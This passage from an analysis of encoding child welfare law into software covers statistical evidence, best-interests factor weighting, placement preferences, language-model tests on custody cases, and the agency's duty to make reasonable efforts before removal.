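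In 2024 the Washington State Legislature added a clause about fentanyl and similar drugs. The amended text, which *House Bill 2660* (2026) reproduces, requires judges to give "great weight" to how lethal these drugs are and to public health guidance about them. A model could encode "great weight" as a larger coefficient, but a judge must still apply the causal test. The judge can rely on the guidance to establish that the drug kills small children, but still needs evidence that the particular child could come into contact with it.

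Critics say the law leaves children in danger. FOX 13 Seattle's *Fight to reform WA's 'stunning' child welfare crisis stalls in Legislature* reports that state representative Travis Couture argued that imminence is a measure of time and that "nobody, Mr. Speaker, has a crystal ball". His objection to the word "imminent" is fair, since a toddler may live near fentanyl for months before swallowing any. The law's lead sponsor, Lillian Ortiz-Self, said in earlier debates that courts now know they can remove a child because of opioids.

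The figures do not settle the argument. The removal figures in the table come from FOX 13 Seattle, and the figures for deaths and near-deaths come from Goldstein-Street (2026), *WA child welfare deaths drop significantly after record year*. These deaths and near-deaths involve maltreatment of children who had been in contact with the agency during the previous year.

| Year | Children entering out-of-home care | Deaths and near-deaths |
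|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 4,000 | Not given |
| 2022 | Not given | 43 |
| 2023 | Not given | 51 |
| 2024 | About 2,800 | 48 |
| 2025 | About 3,200 | 58 |

Incidents peaked in 2025, when removals were rising again. If the law were the main cause, the peak should probably have come in the year with the fewest removals. About half of the 2025 incidents involved fentanyl. There were seven incidents in the first quarter of 2026, down from 22 a year earlier, while opioid overdoses in general were also declining. The drug supply may explain much of this, although the law could still have made some cases worse. Critics often cite the case of a girl who disappeared in 2021 after the state returned her to her parents, but that happened before the law took effect. Several bills to change the law failed in 2026.

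### The dispute over statistical evidence

Legal scholars and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a high base rate (how common something is in a group) can justify a finding against one member of the group. In L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. If the organizer sues a spectator picked at random, the chance that this person did not pay is 50.1%. If preponderance just means more than 50%, the organizer should win, and could then win against every other spectator, including the 499 who paid. Most people find this unacceptable, but it is harder to explain why.

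Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against a person must have a causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a man is accused of entering a stadium without paying, and a witness reports seeing him climb the fence, his climbing it caused the report. The number of tickets sold has no such connection to him. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test: whether the evidence would probably have been different if the accusation were false. They also argued that people have less reason to obey the law if the evidence against them will be the same either way. A parent with an old jail record is in a similar position if the record raises the risk score no matter how well the parent now cares for the child.

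Thomson's causal connection differs from the federal regulation's because it runs from the disputed event to the evidence. Future damage to a child cannot have caused any evidence yet, so no forecast could pass Thomson's test directly. The regulation requires evidence of present conditions, such as pills within a toddler's reach, and an account of how they are likely to harm the child.

Frederick Schauer gave the best-known reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court believes an eyewitness because people who saw something in similar conditions are usually right. If such witnesses are wrong one time in ten, courts that rely on them will sometimes rule against innocent people, and nobody will know which ones. DNA evidence also depends on how common a genetic profile is in the population. People who decide without a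 model also use group patterns, as Burger did with unmarried fathers, and rarely test them.

Schauer is right that statistical evidence cannot be cleanly separated from other evidence. The expert witness in an Indian child welfare case also draws on what happened to other families, but applies that knowledge to facts about this home, which the parent can dispute. In a DNA case, a general frequency is applied to a sample from the crime scene. A risk score also uses facts about the parent, such as a jail record, but those facts may have nothing to do with whatever endangers the child. That is a good reason to reject the score as proof, and it does not require a general objection to statistical evidence.

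Glaberson argues that child welfare agencies already commit "epistemic injustice" against parents, wronging them by discounting what they know, and that risk models extend this injustice. Her argument strengthens the case for an individual hearing, where a mother can explain that her sister sleeps at the house when she works nights. It is weaker against scoring at the hotline, because the screener often decides without speaking to the parent. But Glaberson would not accept that as a defense of scoring, because she objects to the whole system.

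### A perfect score at the hotline and in court

A much better model than any agency has could predict serious harm instead of removal and identify 100 families, each with a 96% chance of harm. That probability is higher than every figure the judges in the *Fatico* survey gave for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

If courts terminated parental rights in all 100 families because of the score, they would be wrong about roughly four. The parents in those four families could not clear themselves, because nothing they proved about their own homes would change the rate for the group. Under the federal rule for Indian children, the state would lose all 100 cases unless it brought evidence about each home. If the state then failed to prove a case in which the danger was real, the child would remain at risk. This would probably happen less often than the 96% suggests, because conditions that seriously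 harm a child often leave signs that an investigator can find.

Using the score as one piece of evidence among many would be less objectionable, but it would add little. The judge may already have heard about the earlier reports and the jail term, and would be counting them twice by also considering the score.

If the agency only investigates the 100 families, about four get a visit they did not need, and the agency learns which four by visiting. The objection to bare statistics is much weaker at this stage because nobody has made a finding against a parent yet. Schauer's reply is strongest here, since a screener with limited time has to choose among families on incomplete information and would use some generalization even without a model.

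Whatever the score, the screener still has to decide whether the allegation meets the state's definition. Closing a report because of a low score is riskier than opening one because of a high score. If Allegheny County's low-risk default led a screener to close the teacher's report, nobody would visit, so nobody would discover that this family was an exception to the pattern. Scores best fit the requirement of individual proof when agencies use them to decide which accepted reports an investigator should look at first.

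The score may be why an investigator went to the house, but it should not count as a reason to remove the child, even for a night. The request for removal has to rest on what the investigator found there. For an Indian child, the emergency petition should include a specific and detailed account of the circumstances, and the removal must end as soon as it is no longer necessary to prevent imminent physical harm. A two-year forecast cannot show when removal has stopped being necessary.

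## Encoding the best-interests factors

Once a court has found that the state may intervene in a family, it has to decide which arrangement would be best for the child. For the seven-year-old, a judge might have to choose between a return home with childcare at night, a grandmother's house and a foster family. Software can easily compare options on a list of factors, and many states have put such a list in a statute. But the statutes rarely say how much weight each factor should get, and the choice of home can depend on those weights.

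### How states define best interests

Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Determining the Best Interests of the Child* (2024), a federal survey of state law current to September 2023, lists only Montana and Puerto Rico as having a standard definition of "best interests of the child." Montana's definition ended with any other factor the court considered relevant, which left judges about as free as they would have been without a definition.

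Statutes more often set out general goals. About 32 states mention keeping families together and avoiding removal, 31 mention the child's health and safety, and 22 mention timely decisions about a permanent home. These goals can conflict. Giving the seven-year-old's mother another six months to arrange childcare might keep the family together, but it would delay a permanent home.

In the 2016 edition of its survey, Child Welfare Information Gateway counted about 22 states, plus the District of Columbia, whose statutes list best-interests factors. Eight of those states and the District required courts to consider every listed factor. The other 14 told courts to consider all relevant factors, listed or not. Texas Public Policy Foundation (2022), an advocacy group, gives the same numbers for June 2020 and adds that three states named factors courts may not consider.

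In *Best Interests of the Child and the Expanding Family*, Tang (2024) counted 43 states with lists of factors in their statutes on custody disputes between parents. A state can have a list for those disputes and none for child protection. Minnesota's custody statute has twelve factors, for example, yet the 2016 federal survey put Minnesota among the states that give courts only general guidance. A model builder who searches a state's code for "best interests" may therefore find the wrong list. In Idaho, according to a report from the state legislature, foster care and adoption decisions follow the definition in juvenile law, not the one in family law.

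### Illinois, Michigan and Montana

Three statutes show how much the lists differ. The Illinois General Assembly's *705 ILCS 405/1-3* applies to juvenile court cases, in which the state has already intervened. The Michigan Legislature's *Child Custody Act of 1970* (1970) applies to custody disputes, usually between parents. The Montana Legislature's *Best Interests of Child* (2025), which passed after the federal survey's cutoff date, applies to both kinds of case.

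| | Illinois | Michigan | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | State intervention | Custody disputes | Any best-interests decision |
| Factors | 10 | 12, including "any other factor" | 17, and courts may add others |
| What the court must do | Consider all of them, in the context of the child's age and developmental needs | Consider, evaluate and determine their "sum total" | Consider those that are present |
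| Weights | None | None | None required, but the court must explain its decision |

The Illinois list includes the risks of entering and living in substitute care. Michigan's list has no such factor, because a dispute between two parents does not normally involve foster care. A Michigan court considers the "moral fitness" of each side and whether each parent would support the child's relationship with the other. That last factor is hard to apply when the choice is between a foster family and a grandmother.

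Michigan Courts' *Requirements for “Best Interest” Step*, part of a handbook for judges, says that judges may still use the custody list when the state is trying to end a parent's rights, but must make an individual decision. Montana's general list also shows its roots in divorce law, since it includes the parents' wishes about custody and whether a party completed a court-ordered parenting course. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway, Texas's list for children in state care starts with a presumption that prompt and permanent placement in a safe environment is in the child's best interests.

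Factors in the same list can also overlap. Illinois's list includes the child's sense of security, sense of familiarity, continuity of affection and need for permanence. A child who has spent three happy years with one foster family would probably score high on all four, so a program that added up the scores would count much the same fact four times.

### Michigan's "sum total"

Michigan's courts have refused to read the state's test as addition, even though it uses the phrase "sum total." *Best Interests of Minor Child*, a guide to best-interests decisions, quotes a 1980 case in which the court called the task much harder than "merely tallying runs, hits and errors" after a baseball game.

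In *McCain v. McCain* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1998), the trial judge had found the parents equal on eight factors. Three factors, concerning religious upbringing, material support and judgment about schooling, favored the father. Only the factor about supporting the child's relationship with the other parent favored the mother. On that factor, the judge wrote that the father would "go out of his way to try to destroy" the children's relationship with their mother. The judge still gave the father custody, and the mother appealed.

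The Court of Appeals upheld the decision. It said the factors need not have equal weight, relying on an earlier case, *Heid*, which had rejected "the rigid application of a mathematical formulation". But it held that the trial judge did not have to let one factor outweigh all the others. The opinion does not rule out a different judge giving the mother's factor more weight than the father's three together. In 2023, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Sanders v. Fox* (2023), the same court went further and held that a trial court need not state what weight, if any, it gave each factor.

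Michigan law allows a range of weights, and an appeals court steps in only when a judge goes outside it. A program needs exact weights, so its builder would have to pick one set from that range, which the program would apply to every family.

### Mnookin's argument

In *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Mnookin argued that the best-interests standard is indeterminate, meaning that the law and the facts together often do not settle the answer. He described what a fully rational judge would have to do. For each possible home, the judge would list the ways the child's life might turn out, estimate the probability of each, and decide how good each would be for the child:

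value of a home = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Mnookin thought judges usually lacked both the probabilities and the values. The probabilities require predicting how a particular child will do with particular adults years ahead, which he thought psychology could not do. Even with perfect predictions, a judge would have to choose between, say, a warm but chaotic childhood and a strict one that leads to a better education, and decide whether the child's happiness at ten matters more than at thirty. Mnookin wrote that the question of what is best for a child was "no less ultimate than the purposes and values of life itself", and the statutes do not settle it.

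*Painter v. Bannister* (1966) has both problems. After his wife died, Harold Painter left his young son Mark with the boy's grandparents and later asked for him back. The Iowa Supreme Court left Mark with the grandparents, whose home it considered stable and conventional. It predicted that life with the father would be "unstable, unconventional, arty, Bohemian, and probably intellectually stimulating". Many parents would want an intellectually stimulating home for their own child. Under *Troxel*, a court today would also have to give more weight to a fit parent's wishes.

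Mnookin thought some cases were easy. If one home puts a child in immediate physical danger, almost any set of values leads to the same choice. He therefore wanted the state's power to remove children to depend on a narrower test of danger.

Some scholars accept the problem but doubt that it is so serious in practice. Carl Schneider argued in 1991 that judges have less freedom than the statutes suggest, because precedent, professional habits and expert advice constrain them, and that fixed rules would treat unusual families badly. Stephen Parker argued in 1994 that people in one society share many conventions about what children need, so a standard that is open in theory can be fairly settled in practice. Parker's argument is weaker in child welfare cases, where the judge and the family often come from different communities and may not share those conventions.

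Other writers wanted to change the standard. In 1992 Elizabeth Scott proposed that separated parents divide a child's time roughly as they had divided the care before. Her rule relies on a fact about the past instead of a forecast, but it would not help a judge choose between a grandmother and a foster family if neither has raised the child. Jon Elster agreed with much of Mnookin's argument and added in 1987 that the inquiry itself can hurt the child, so a quick decision by a crude rule may be better than a slow and careful one. Tang proposes making the lists of factors mandatory and requiring judges to write findings on each one. Judges would then consider the same factors, though they could still weigh them differently.

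A good predictive model would answer the half of Mnookin's objection that concerns prediction. It might estimate the chance that a placement will last, or that a child will finish school, better than a judge can after a short hearing. But the judge would still have to decide how much finishing school matters compared with living near a brother, however accurate the estimates were.

### A weighted sum

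The simplest way to encode a list of factors is to rate each home on each factor, multiply each rating by a weight, and add up the results. Suppose Home A is the grandmother's house. The child loves her but would have to change schools. Home B is a foster family near the child's present school. An evaluator rates both out of ten on safety, attachment and continuity:

| | Safety | Attachment | Continuity | Weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
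|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 7 | 9 | 4 | **7.4** | 6.5 |
| Home B | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | **7.9** |

With the first set of weights, Home A's total is 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.4, and the grandmother wins. With the second set, the foster family wins easily. Both sets look reasonable, and the facts about the homes are the same in each case. If the weight on continuity stays at 0.2, the grandmother wins when the weight on attachment is above 0.4 and loses when it is below 0.4.

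The result also depends on how an evaluator scales the ratings. Another evaluator might agree that the child is closer to the grandmother but rate the two homes 8 and 7 for attachment instead of 9 and 5. With the first set of weights, the totals become 6.9 and 7.8, so the foster family scores higher. A statute that lists "attachment" as a factor does not define one point of attachment or how many points of safety it is worth.

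As in other models that add up weighted facts, a good feature can make up for a dangerous one. With the first set of weights, a home that rates 2 for safety and 10 for the other two factors scores 7.6, higher than both A and B. This result would be plainly wrong, because the federal survey describes the child's safety and well-being as the paramount concern. A separate minimum safety rating would prevent it, but someone would have to set that minimum.

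Illinois's instruction to consider factors in the context of the child's age is harder to encode. A fifteen-year-old's wish to live with an aunt should probably count for more than a four-year-old's, so one weight for "wishes" cannot be right for both. Separate weights for each age group would help, but the builder would then need to justify each set.

Fitting the weights to data could remove some factors altogether, as it did with most of the predictors for the second Allegheny model. A model fitted this way might drop the child's cultural ties, which Illinois courts must consider. A judge may also decide that cultural ties make no difference in a particular case, but only after hearing about that child, whereas the fitted model would leave them out of every case in advance.

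### Where the weights could come from

A legislature could write the weights into the statute. Illinois, Michigan and Montana did not, and Montana expressly told courts that they need not assign any. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes US custody statutes as often giving explicit instructions on weighting, but its example, Minnesota, only forbids courts to treat any single factor as decisive, which limits the weights without fixing them. Legislators have good reason not to fix them, because they would have to defend the same ratio, such as attachment counting two and a half times as much as continuity, for a baby placed at birth and for a teenager with one year of school left.

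Past rulings are a more tempting source of weights, because a program can learn from them without anyone having to vote. Zambrano tried something close to this with 18,937 French appeal court rulings, made between 2007 and 2017, on where children should live after their parents separated. Language models extracted the facts of each case, and other machine learning models predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Some models each learned from one judge's rulings, and a general model learned from all the judges' rulings.

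The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of nearly 93%, compared with about 83% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The F1 score combines how often a model's predictions are right with how many of the actual outcomes it finds, and 100% is perfect. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges. Zambrano concludes that a judge's identity measurably affects the result.

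The judges did not decide the same cases, so some may be easier to predict only because their cases were more uniform. Comparing the best of many small models with one large model also favors the small models. Local differences were large too, with fathers winning 16.3% of the rulings in Paris and 25.5% in Caen. Still, if judges weigh the factors differently, the weights in a pooled model are an average that may not match any judge's view. French law also gives judges little guidance on these cases, so differences between judges could be smaller in US states with mandatory lists of factors.

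Rulings are also limited as a source of weights because they record which home the judge chose, not how the child did there. Researchers could instead try to learn the weights from outcomes, by following children for years and checking which factors went with better lives. But they would see each child only in the chosen home, so they would have to estimate how the child would have done elsewhere. They would also have to decide which outcomes to measure, because the weights that best predict school results would differ from those that best predict whether a placement lasts. Choosing between them is the question of values that Mnookin said the law leaves open.

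### Orders of preference

Some placement laws avoid weights by ranking the options. Under the Indian Child Welfare Act, a court that approves an adoption must prefer a member of the child's extended family, then another member of the child's tribe, then another Indian family. The list for foster care has four steps:

1. a member of the child's extended family
2. a foster home that the tribe has licensed, approved or specified
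3. an Indian foster home that another licensing authority has approved
4. an institution that the tribe has approved or an Indian organization runs, with a suitable program

A tribe can replace the default order of placement preferences with its own. A program could apply either order by removing unsuitable homes, ranking the rest, and choosing the highest. It would not need a measure of how much better an aunt's home is than a tribal foster home. Encoding preserves the ranking, provided that the agency has looked for relatives and recorded each home's category correctly.

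A court can depart from the order for "good cause", a standard that requires judgment. Under the federal regulations, good cause may rest on a parent's request, the wishes of a child who is old enough, a sibling bond, the child's extraordinary needs, or the lack of a suitable home after a diligent search. The regulations also forbid a departure based solely on ordinary bonding that came from a placement made in violation of the Act. A rating of 9 for attachment doesn't show how the attachment arose, so a weighted sum would count it in favor of departure even if it formed because an agency kept the child in an unlawful placement.

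In other cases, preferences for relatives are usually weaker. The federal funding law, as Child Welfare Information Gateway quotes it, requires states to "consider giving preference to an adult relative" over an unrelated caregiver. A program that always ranked relatives first would apply a fixed preference where the law only requires states to consider one.

The factors that apply also depend on who is making the decision and when. The Michigan Supreme Court (2014) held that the state's preference for relatives applies when the agency first places a child after removal, but not when a court later decides whether to appoint a guardian. The judge then decides what is best for the child and may choose which factors are relevant, including those in the custody and adoption statutes. In that case, a grandmother sought guardianship of children whose foster parents hoped to adopt them. A program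 that still applied the preference would have favored her for a reason that no longer applied.

A ranking can put an aunt the child has never met ahead of a foster mother who has raised the child for three years. Exceptions such as good cause deal with some of these cases, and each one brings back some of the judgment the ranking was supposed to avoid. But a family can at least read the order and argue about where a home belongs in it.

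### Matching children with foster homes

A typical placement-matching tool would score each possible pair of child and home, perhaps by the estimated chance that the placement will last a year, and recommend the pairs with high scores. Focal News reports that Indiana has launched a pilot to match foster children using an algorithm. In announcing its federal grant, the Indiana Department of Child Services described the money as support for predictive risk models and did not mention matching, so the announcement does not show which outcome would count as a good match.

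Placement stability would be an easy outcome to train a model on, because agencies record every move, and a reasonable one, because moving between homes is hard on children. But a placement can last because the child is thriving, or because the child has stopped complaining and the agency has no other bed. A model trained on stability would count both as successes.

The number of available homes creates a different problem. Suppose two children need a placement and two homes are free, with these scores for each match:

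| | Home X | Home Y |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-old | 9 | 8 |
| Teenager | 8 | 3 |

Sending the seven-year-old to Home X and the teenager to Home Y gives a total of 12. Swapping them gives 16, so a program that maximizes the total would put the seven-year-old in Home Y. A sensible placement worker would probably do the same. But the legal test is what would be best for the particular child, and for the seven-year-old that is Home X. An agency short of foster homes has to make such trade-offs with or without software. Indiana's grant also supports a federal campaign to improve the ratio of foster homes to children, and having more homes might improve matches more than a better score would.

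Adoption agencies have had mixed experience with matching software. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that Virginia and Georgia had dropped Family-Match, a program that pairs foster children with adoptive families, after trial runs produced few adoptions.

### The child's wishes

As of a 2016 federal survey, about 12 states and the District of Columbia required courts to consider the child's wishes. Maine and Massachusetts did so from age 12. Michigan has no fixed age, so the judge decides whether the child is old enough to express a reasonable preference. Illinois courts consider not only the child's stated wishes but also where the child "actually feels love", rather than where adults think the child should feel it.

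A database can store a preference such as "wants to live with grandmother", but somebody has to ask the child first. Programmers often fill a blank field with an average value or leave that factor out of the sum. In a custody case that reached the Michigan Court of Appeals (2021), the trial judge had declined to make findings on the child's preference. Michigan's statute makes an exception for a child too young to express a preference, but not for an older child whom nobody has asked. A program therefore has to distinguish a child who could not give a preference from one who was never asked. If the child was never asked, the program should stop and alert the court that the preference is missing.

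The weight a judge gives a child's stated wishes depends on things that are hard to record in a data field. A child may ask to go home because a parent has promised a dog, or because the child is afraid to say anything else. Montana's list of factors separately includes manipulation by parents who try to draw the child into their dispute, and a judge who suspects it might give the child's words less weight. A program could record that suspicion, but someone has to form it by talking to the child.

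### Asking a language model to apply the factors

A language model can read the whole file and discuss each factor in words, so nobody has to rate attachment out of ten or choose a weight. But the model still has to favor one home, and in doing so it in effect weights the factors. Nobody chose those weights, and they may change from one answer to the next.

The closest tests concern custody disputes between parents. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should share the children's time, which Czech judges decide according to the child's best interests. The researchers added one damaging fact about one parent, such as heavy drinking, and asked each question 20 times. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The table shows the average share of time the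 models gave a parent who moves the children three hours away and changes their school without the other parent's consent.

| Model | Adam moves | Parent1 moves | Eve moves | Parent2 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 58% | 55% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 34% | 70% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 42% | 74% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50% | 49% | 54% | 52% |

On the same facts, one model gave Adam 29% of the children's time and another gave him 59%. An agency that chose between these models would also be choosing how much weight to give a unilateral move, probably without knowing it. Repeated answers from the same model varied too. Gemini's answers for Adam had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a father who asked twice could easily have received very different advice.

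Most of the gap between Adam and Eve, which looks like sex bias, remains in the version without names. Parent2, like Eve, had taken parental leave and earned less, and the models may have given weight to that history of care. It is harder to explain why, when the parent had repeatedly hurt the children, Claude gave Parent2 an average of 3% of the parenting time and Eve 67%. The name may have made that much difference, or Claude may sometimes have reported the other parent's share. This is difficult to check because the researchers mostly kept only the extracted percentages. They call the results preliminary and did no significance tests, and most of the models were small, cheap ones that are now well behind the best.

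Small models are still relevant because an agency that is not allowed to send confidential files to an outside company has to run a model on its own computers. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) tested two small models under this restriction, using real questionnaires from homeless people in St. Louis. Each model compared households in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking of who needed help most. They ran each model twice on the same data and measured the correlation between its two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. For families, the correlation was 0.13 for one model and 0.28 for the other, and across all the groups it ranged from 0.03 to 0.48.

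Larger models in the same study were more consistent. When they compared ten pairs of invented households, each model tended to give the same answer every time it saw the same pair. But when shown only a forecast of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, most models gave the more intensive help to the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 nearly always gave it to the higher-risk one. The models had the same forecasts, so the difference was about values, specifically whom the help is for. The best-interests standard leaves a similar question open, so a stronger model's consistency would not show that its answer was right.

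An agency could at least find out a model's hidden weights by changing one fact at a time, as Harašta and colleagues did, and measuring how far the recommendation moves. It could also test whether the model favors whichever side argues better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design, in which one model writes arguments for each side and another decides the case. Persuadability matters in child welfare because the agency usually has more lawyers than the parent.

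Language models may be more useful for preparing the comparison than for making it. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, a model run on local computers at a Canadian agency could identify case notes that showed progress toward a family's goals, but it failed when interpreting the notes required a social worker's judgment. In this limited role, a model could check whether the file contains evidence on each of Illinois's ten factors and whether anyone has asked the child, and it could list the relatives mentioned in the notes.

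The last check could matter a great deal, because a court can choose only among the options it considers. In July 2026, the Michigan Court of Appeals agreed in *In re Dunnaway* that the state had proved grounds for ending a mother's rights to her two children. But it vacated the best-interests finding and told the trial court to reconsider whether the mother's aunt could become the children's guardian instead.

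## Encoding the duty to help before removing a child

A judge can send a child home only if the home is safe enough, which often depends on what the agency did in the months before the hearing. Child welfare law therefore puts duties on the agency as well as the parent. The agency must usually try to help a family before it asks to remove a child, and in some states the judge must also consider the harm that removal would do. A score computed from a family's history doesn't measure the agency's efforts to help or the harm of removal.

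### Reasonable efforts

Under the U.S. Code's *State plan for foster care and adoption assistance*, a state that wants federal foster care money must promise to make "reasonable efforts" to preserve and reunify families. The agency must try to prevent removal before a child enters foster care and to make a safe return possible afterwards. The child's health and safety come first in deciding how much effort is reasonable. For the hungry seven-year-old, the agency might have to offer evening childcare before it asks for an order, and keep offering it if the child enters foster care.

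A court can excuse the agency from these efforts if it finds that the parent did one of several things:

- subjected the child to "aggravated circumstances", which each state defines and which may include abandonment, torture, chronic abuse and sexual abuse
- killed another of their children, or attempted or helped in such a killing
- committed a felony assault that seriously injured one of their children
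- lost the rights to the child's sibling against their will

Once a court finds that an exception applies, it must hold a permanency hearing within 30 days. A program can handle much of this, because it can look up an earlier order terminating parental rights and count 30 days. But the exception allows the agency to stop helping without requiring it to, and only after the court has made its finding. A high predicted risk of harm is not one of the exceptions, so a score of 20 does not release the agency from its duty to help.

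Federal law hardly defines the duty. According to the policy manual of the Administration for Children and Families, the court and the state must decide in each case what level of effort is reasonable, given the family's circumstances and the child's safety. State definitions often add little. North Dakota's, which Counsel Stack reproduces, calls for due diligence in using "appropriate and available services", so an agency might not have to offer night childcare in a county that has none. In Alaska, according to a court decision on FindLaw, a judge first identifies the problem that put the child at risk and then considers the agency's efforts as a whole, so an agency that did nothing for a month may still have made reasonable efforts.

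A judge makes the finding separately for each child, and the state cannot claim federal money for the child's foster care without it. Edwards (2024), a retired judge who advises juvenile courts, calls these findings the most powerful tools juvenile court judges have. But the threat of losing this money is limited, because only about a third of children in foster care receive a federally supported payment.

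### Suter v. Artist M.

Families and children cannot sue in federal court to enforce the federal duty to make reasonable efforts. The U.S. Supreme Court decided this in *Suter v. Artist M.* (1992), a case about children in Cook County, Illinois, who had gone without a caseworker. They argued that the state could not be making reasonable efforts if it had assigned nobody to make them. A trial court had ordered the state to assign a caseworker within three working days of a child's first court date and, if a caseworker left, to assign a replacement within three working days.

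The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Rehnquist found "no further statutory guidance" on how to measure reasonable efforts and wrote that their meaning would vary from case to case. Congress had left enforcement to the federal government, which can cut a state's funding, and to the judge who makes the finding for each child. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, pointed out that two years earlier the Court had let health care providers sue to enforce a Medicaid clause that required "reasonable" payment rates. In 1994 Congress added a section to the U.S. Code that rejected some of the reasoning in *Suter* but kept its holding that individuals cannot sue to enforce the reasonable-efforts requirement.

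The order that the Supreme Court threw out would have been easy to encode, because a program can check whether a caseworker was assigned within three working days. It can also check the caseload limit that Illinois accepted in a separate settlement. Someone with authority can therefore turn part of the duty into measurable rules. But an agency could assign every caseworker on time and still offer the seven-year-old's mother none of the help she needs.

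Past court findings would be a poor substitute for such rules, because a model trained on them would learn to approve almost anything an agency did. When Congress was considering the law, a Senate committee heard that the judge's finding might become a "pro forma exercise in paper shuffling", but was unwilling to assume that judges would take the job so lightly. Critics have since complained that many appeals courts approve whatever the agency did, partly because the children have by then settled with foster parents who hope to adopt them.

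### The harm of removal

New York City had been taking children from mothers whose partners had beaten them, on the ground that the mothers had let their children witness the violence. In *Nicholson v. Scoppetta*, Chief Judge Kaye (2004) wrote for New York's highest court that a child's witnessing violence does not by itself prove neglect or justify removal. A judge "must do more than identify the existence of a risk of serious harm". The judge must also decide whether reasonable efforts could reduce the risk, weigh the risk against the harm that removal might do, and decide which course is best for the child.

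The judge must also consider other ways to end the danger. In one case that Kaye cites, a father had allegedly abused one of his four children. The court ordered him out of the house and left the children at home.

When New York's legislature was adding the best-interests test to its removal law in 1988, the city objected that the test made no sense for a child at imminent risk, because removal was obviously best. An agency that removes every child above a certain risk score follows the same reasoning. Kaye found that the legislature never intended a blanket presumption in favor of removal, and by the time of her ruling the city accepted that the harm of removal was relevant.

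Under the Alaska Statutes' *Health and safety of child and other considerations*, a judge who decides what happens to a child after a finding of abuse or neglect must consider the potential harm of removal and whether the state is able to care for the child. Data about the parents would not reveal facts about the state, such as whether the only available bed is in an office or a hotel.

*The Harm of Child Removal* (Trivedi, 2019) found only two jurisdictions that required courts to consider the harm of removing a child. It argues that removal can harm a child more than staying would, because separation is traumatic and foster care is unstable and often abusive. Washington has since added its own balancing test. The training slides *Harm of Removal Balancing Test* (Washington State Office of Civil Legal Aid, 2023) distinguish a safety plan, which controls a danger immediately without requiring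 the parent to change, from a case plan, which aims to change the parent's behavior over time. A grandmother who sleeps at the house tonight could be part of a safety plan, but a database with a single "services" field would not distinguish her stay from a parenting course that starts in March.

### Two families with the same score

A risk score estimates how likely an event is. To apply the duty to help, a judge needs to know how much an action would change that likelihood. Suppose two families each have a 40% chance that a child will suffer serious harm in the next year, and the agency could offer either of them a housing grant:

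| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without the grant | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of harm with the grant | 10% | 35% |
| Effect of the grant | 30 points | 5 points |

The effect of an action is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm without the action) − P(harm with the action)

A perfect risk model would give both families the same score. If the agency asked to remove both children without having offered the grant, a judge could reasonably find that it had failed in its duty to family A. The grant would have done little for family B, so failing to offer it matters less, but the agency might still owe that family other help, such as drug treatment.

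Weighing the harm of removal requires a third number. Suppose a child who enters foster care has a 15% chance of equally serious harm from the separation or from the placement. Without the grant, both children would be safer in foster care. With the grant, family A's child would be safer at home, where the risk falls to 10%, but family B's child would still face a 35% risk at home and be safer in foster care. Whether family A's child should be removed therefore depends on whether the agency provides the grant. Real cases are harder because there is no agreed way to compare, say, a broken arm with the loss of a mother.

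Ranking families by risk can also direct help to a family that would benefit less from it. Suppose the agency has one grant left, and a third family has a 60% risk that the grant would lower to 55%. A risk ranking would put that family first, but giving the grant to family A would prevent six times as much expected harm.

The scores might not be equal in practice, because past help affects the records that a model learns from. Suppose half of the earlier families received the grant. The average rate of harm was then 25% among families like A, halfway between 40% and 10%, and 37.5% among families like B. The model would rate family A as the safer of the two because the grant works so well for families like it. If an agency withheld the grant because of that low score, family A's risk would be 40%.

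*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) raises a related problem with the study that compared Allegheny County's scores with hospital visits. Agencies are likely to step in once they consider a family high-risk, so later injuries partly depend on what the agency did.

### What happens to children who are removed

Researchers can't measure the effect of foster care by comparing children who entered it with children who stayed at home, because the first group was usually already in more danger. Economists have instead used differences in how often investigators recommend removal, at agencies that assign them to cases more or less by rotation.

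Suppose two investigators each receive 1,000 similar children. The stricter one removes 50, and 200 of the 1,000 are later maltreated again. The more lenient one removes 30, and 206 of the 1,000 are later maltreated again. The stricter investigator made 20 more removals and had six fewer children maltreated again, so each extra removal appears to cut the chance of repeat maltreatment by 6/20, or 30 percentage points.

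That result applies only to children at the margin, whose removal depended on which investigator they were assigned. Three more cases of maltreatment among the children assigned to the stricter investigator would halve the estimate, so these studies need very large numbers of children. The studies also assume that strict and lenient investigators differ only in how often they remove children. If strict investigators also arrange more help for the families they leave together, the method attributes the benefits of that help to removal.

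The first major study of this kind, by the economist Joseph Doyle in 2007, used data from Illinois. He found that school-age children at the margin tended to do better if they stayed at home, with less juvenile delinquency, fewer teenage births and higher earnings. He warned that the estimates were so large that they should be interpreted with caution. In a second study, in 2008, he found that children at the margin were two to three times as likely to enter the adult criminal justice system if they had been in foster care.

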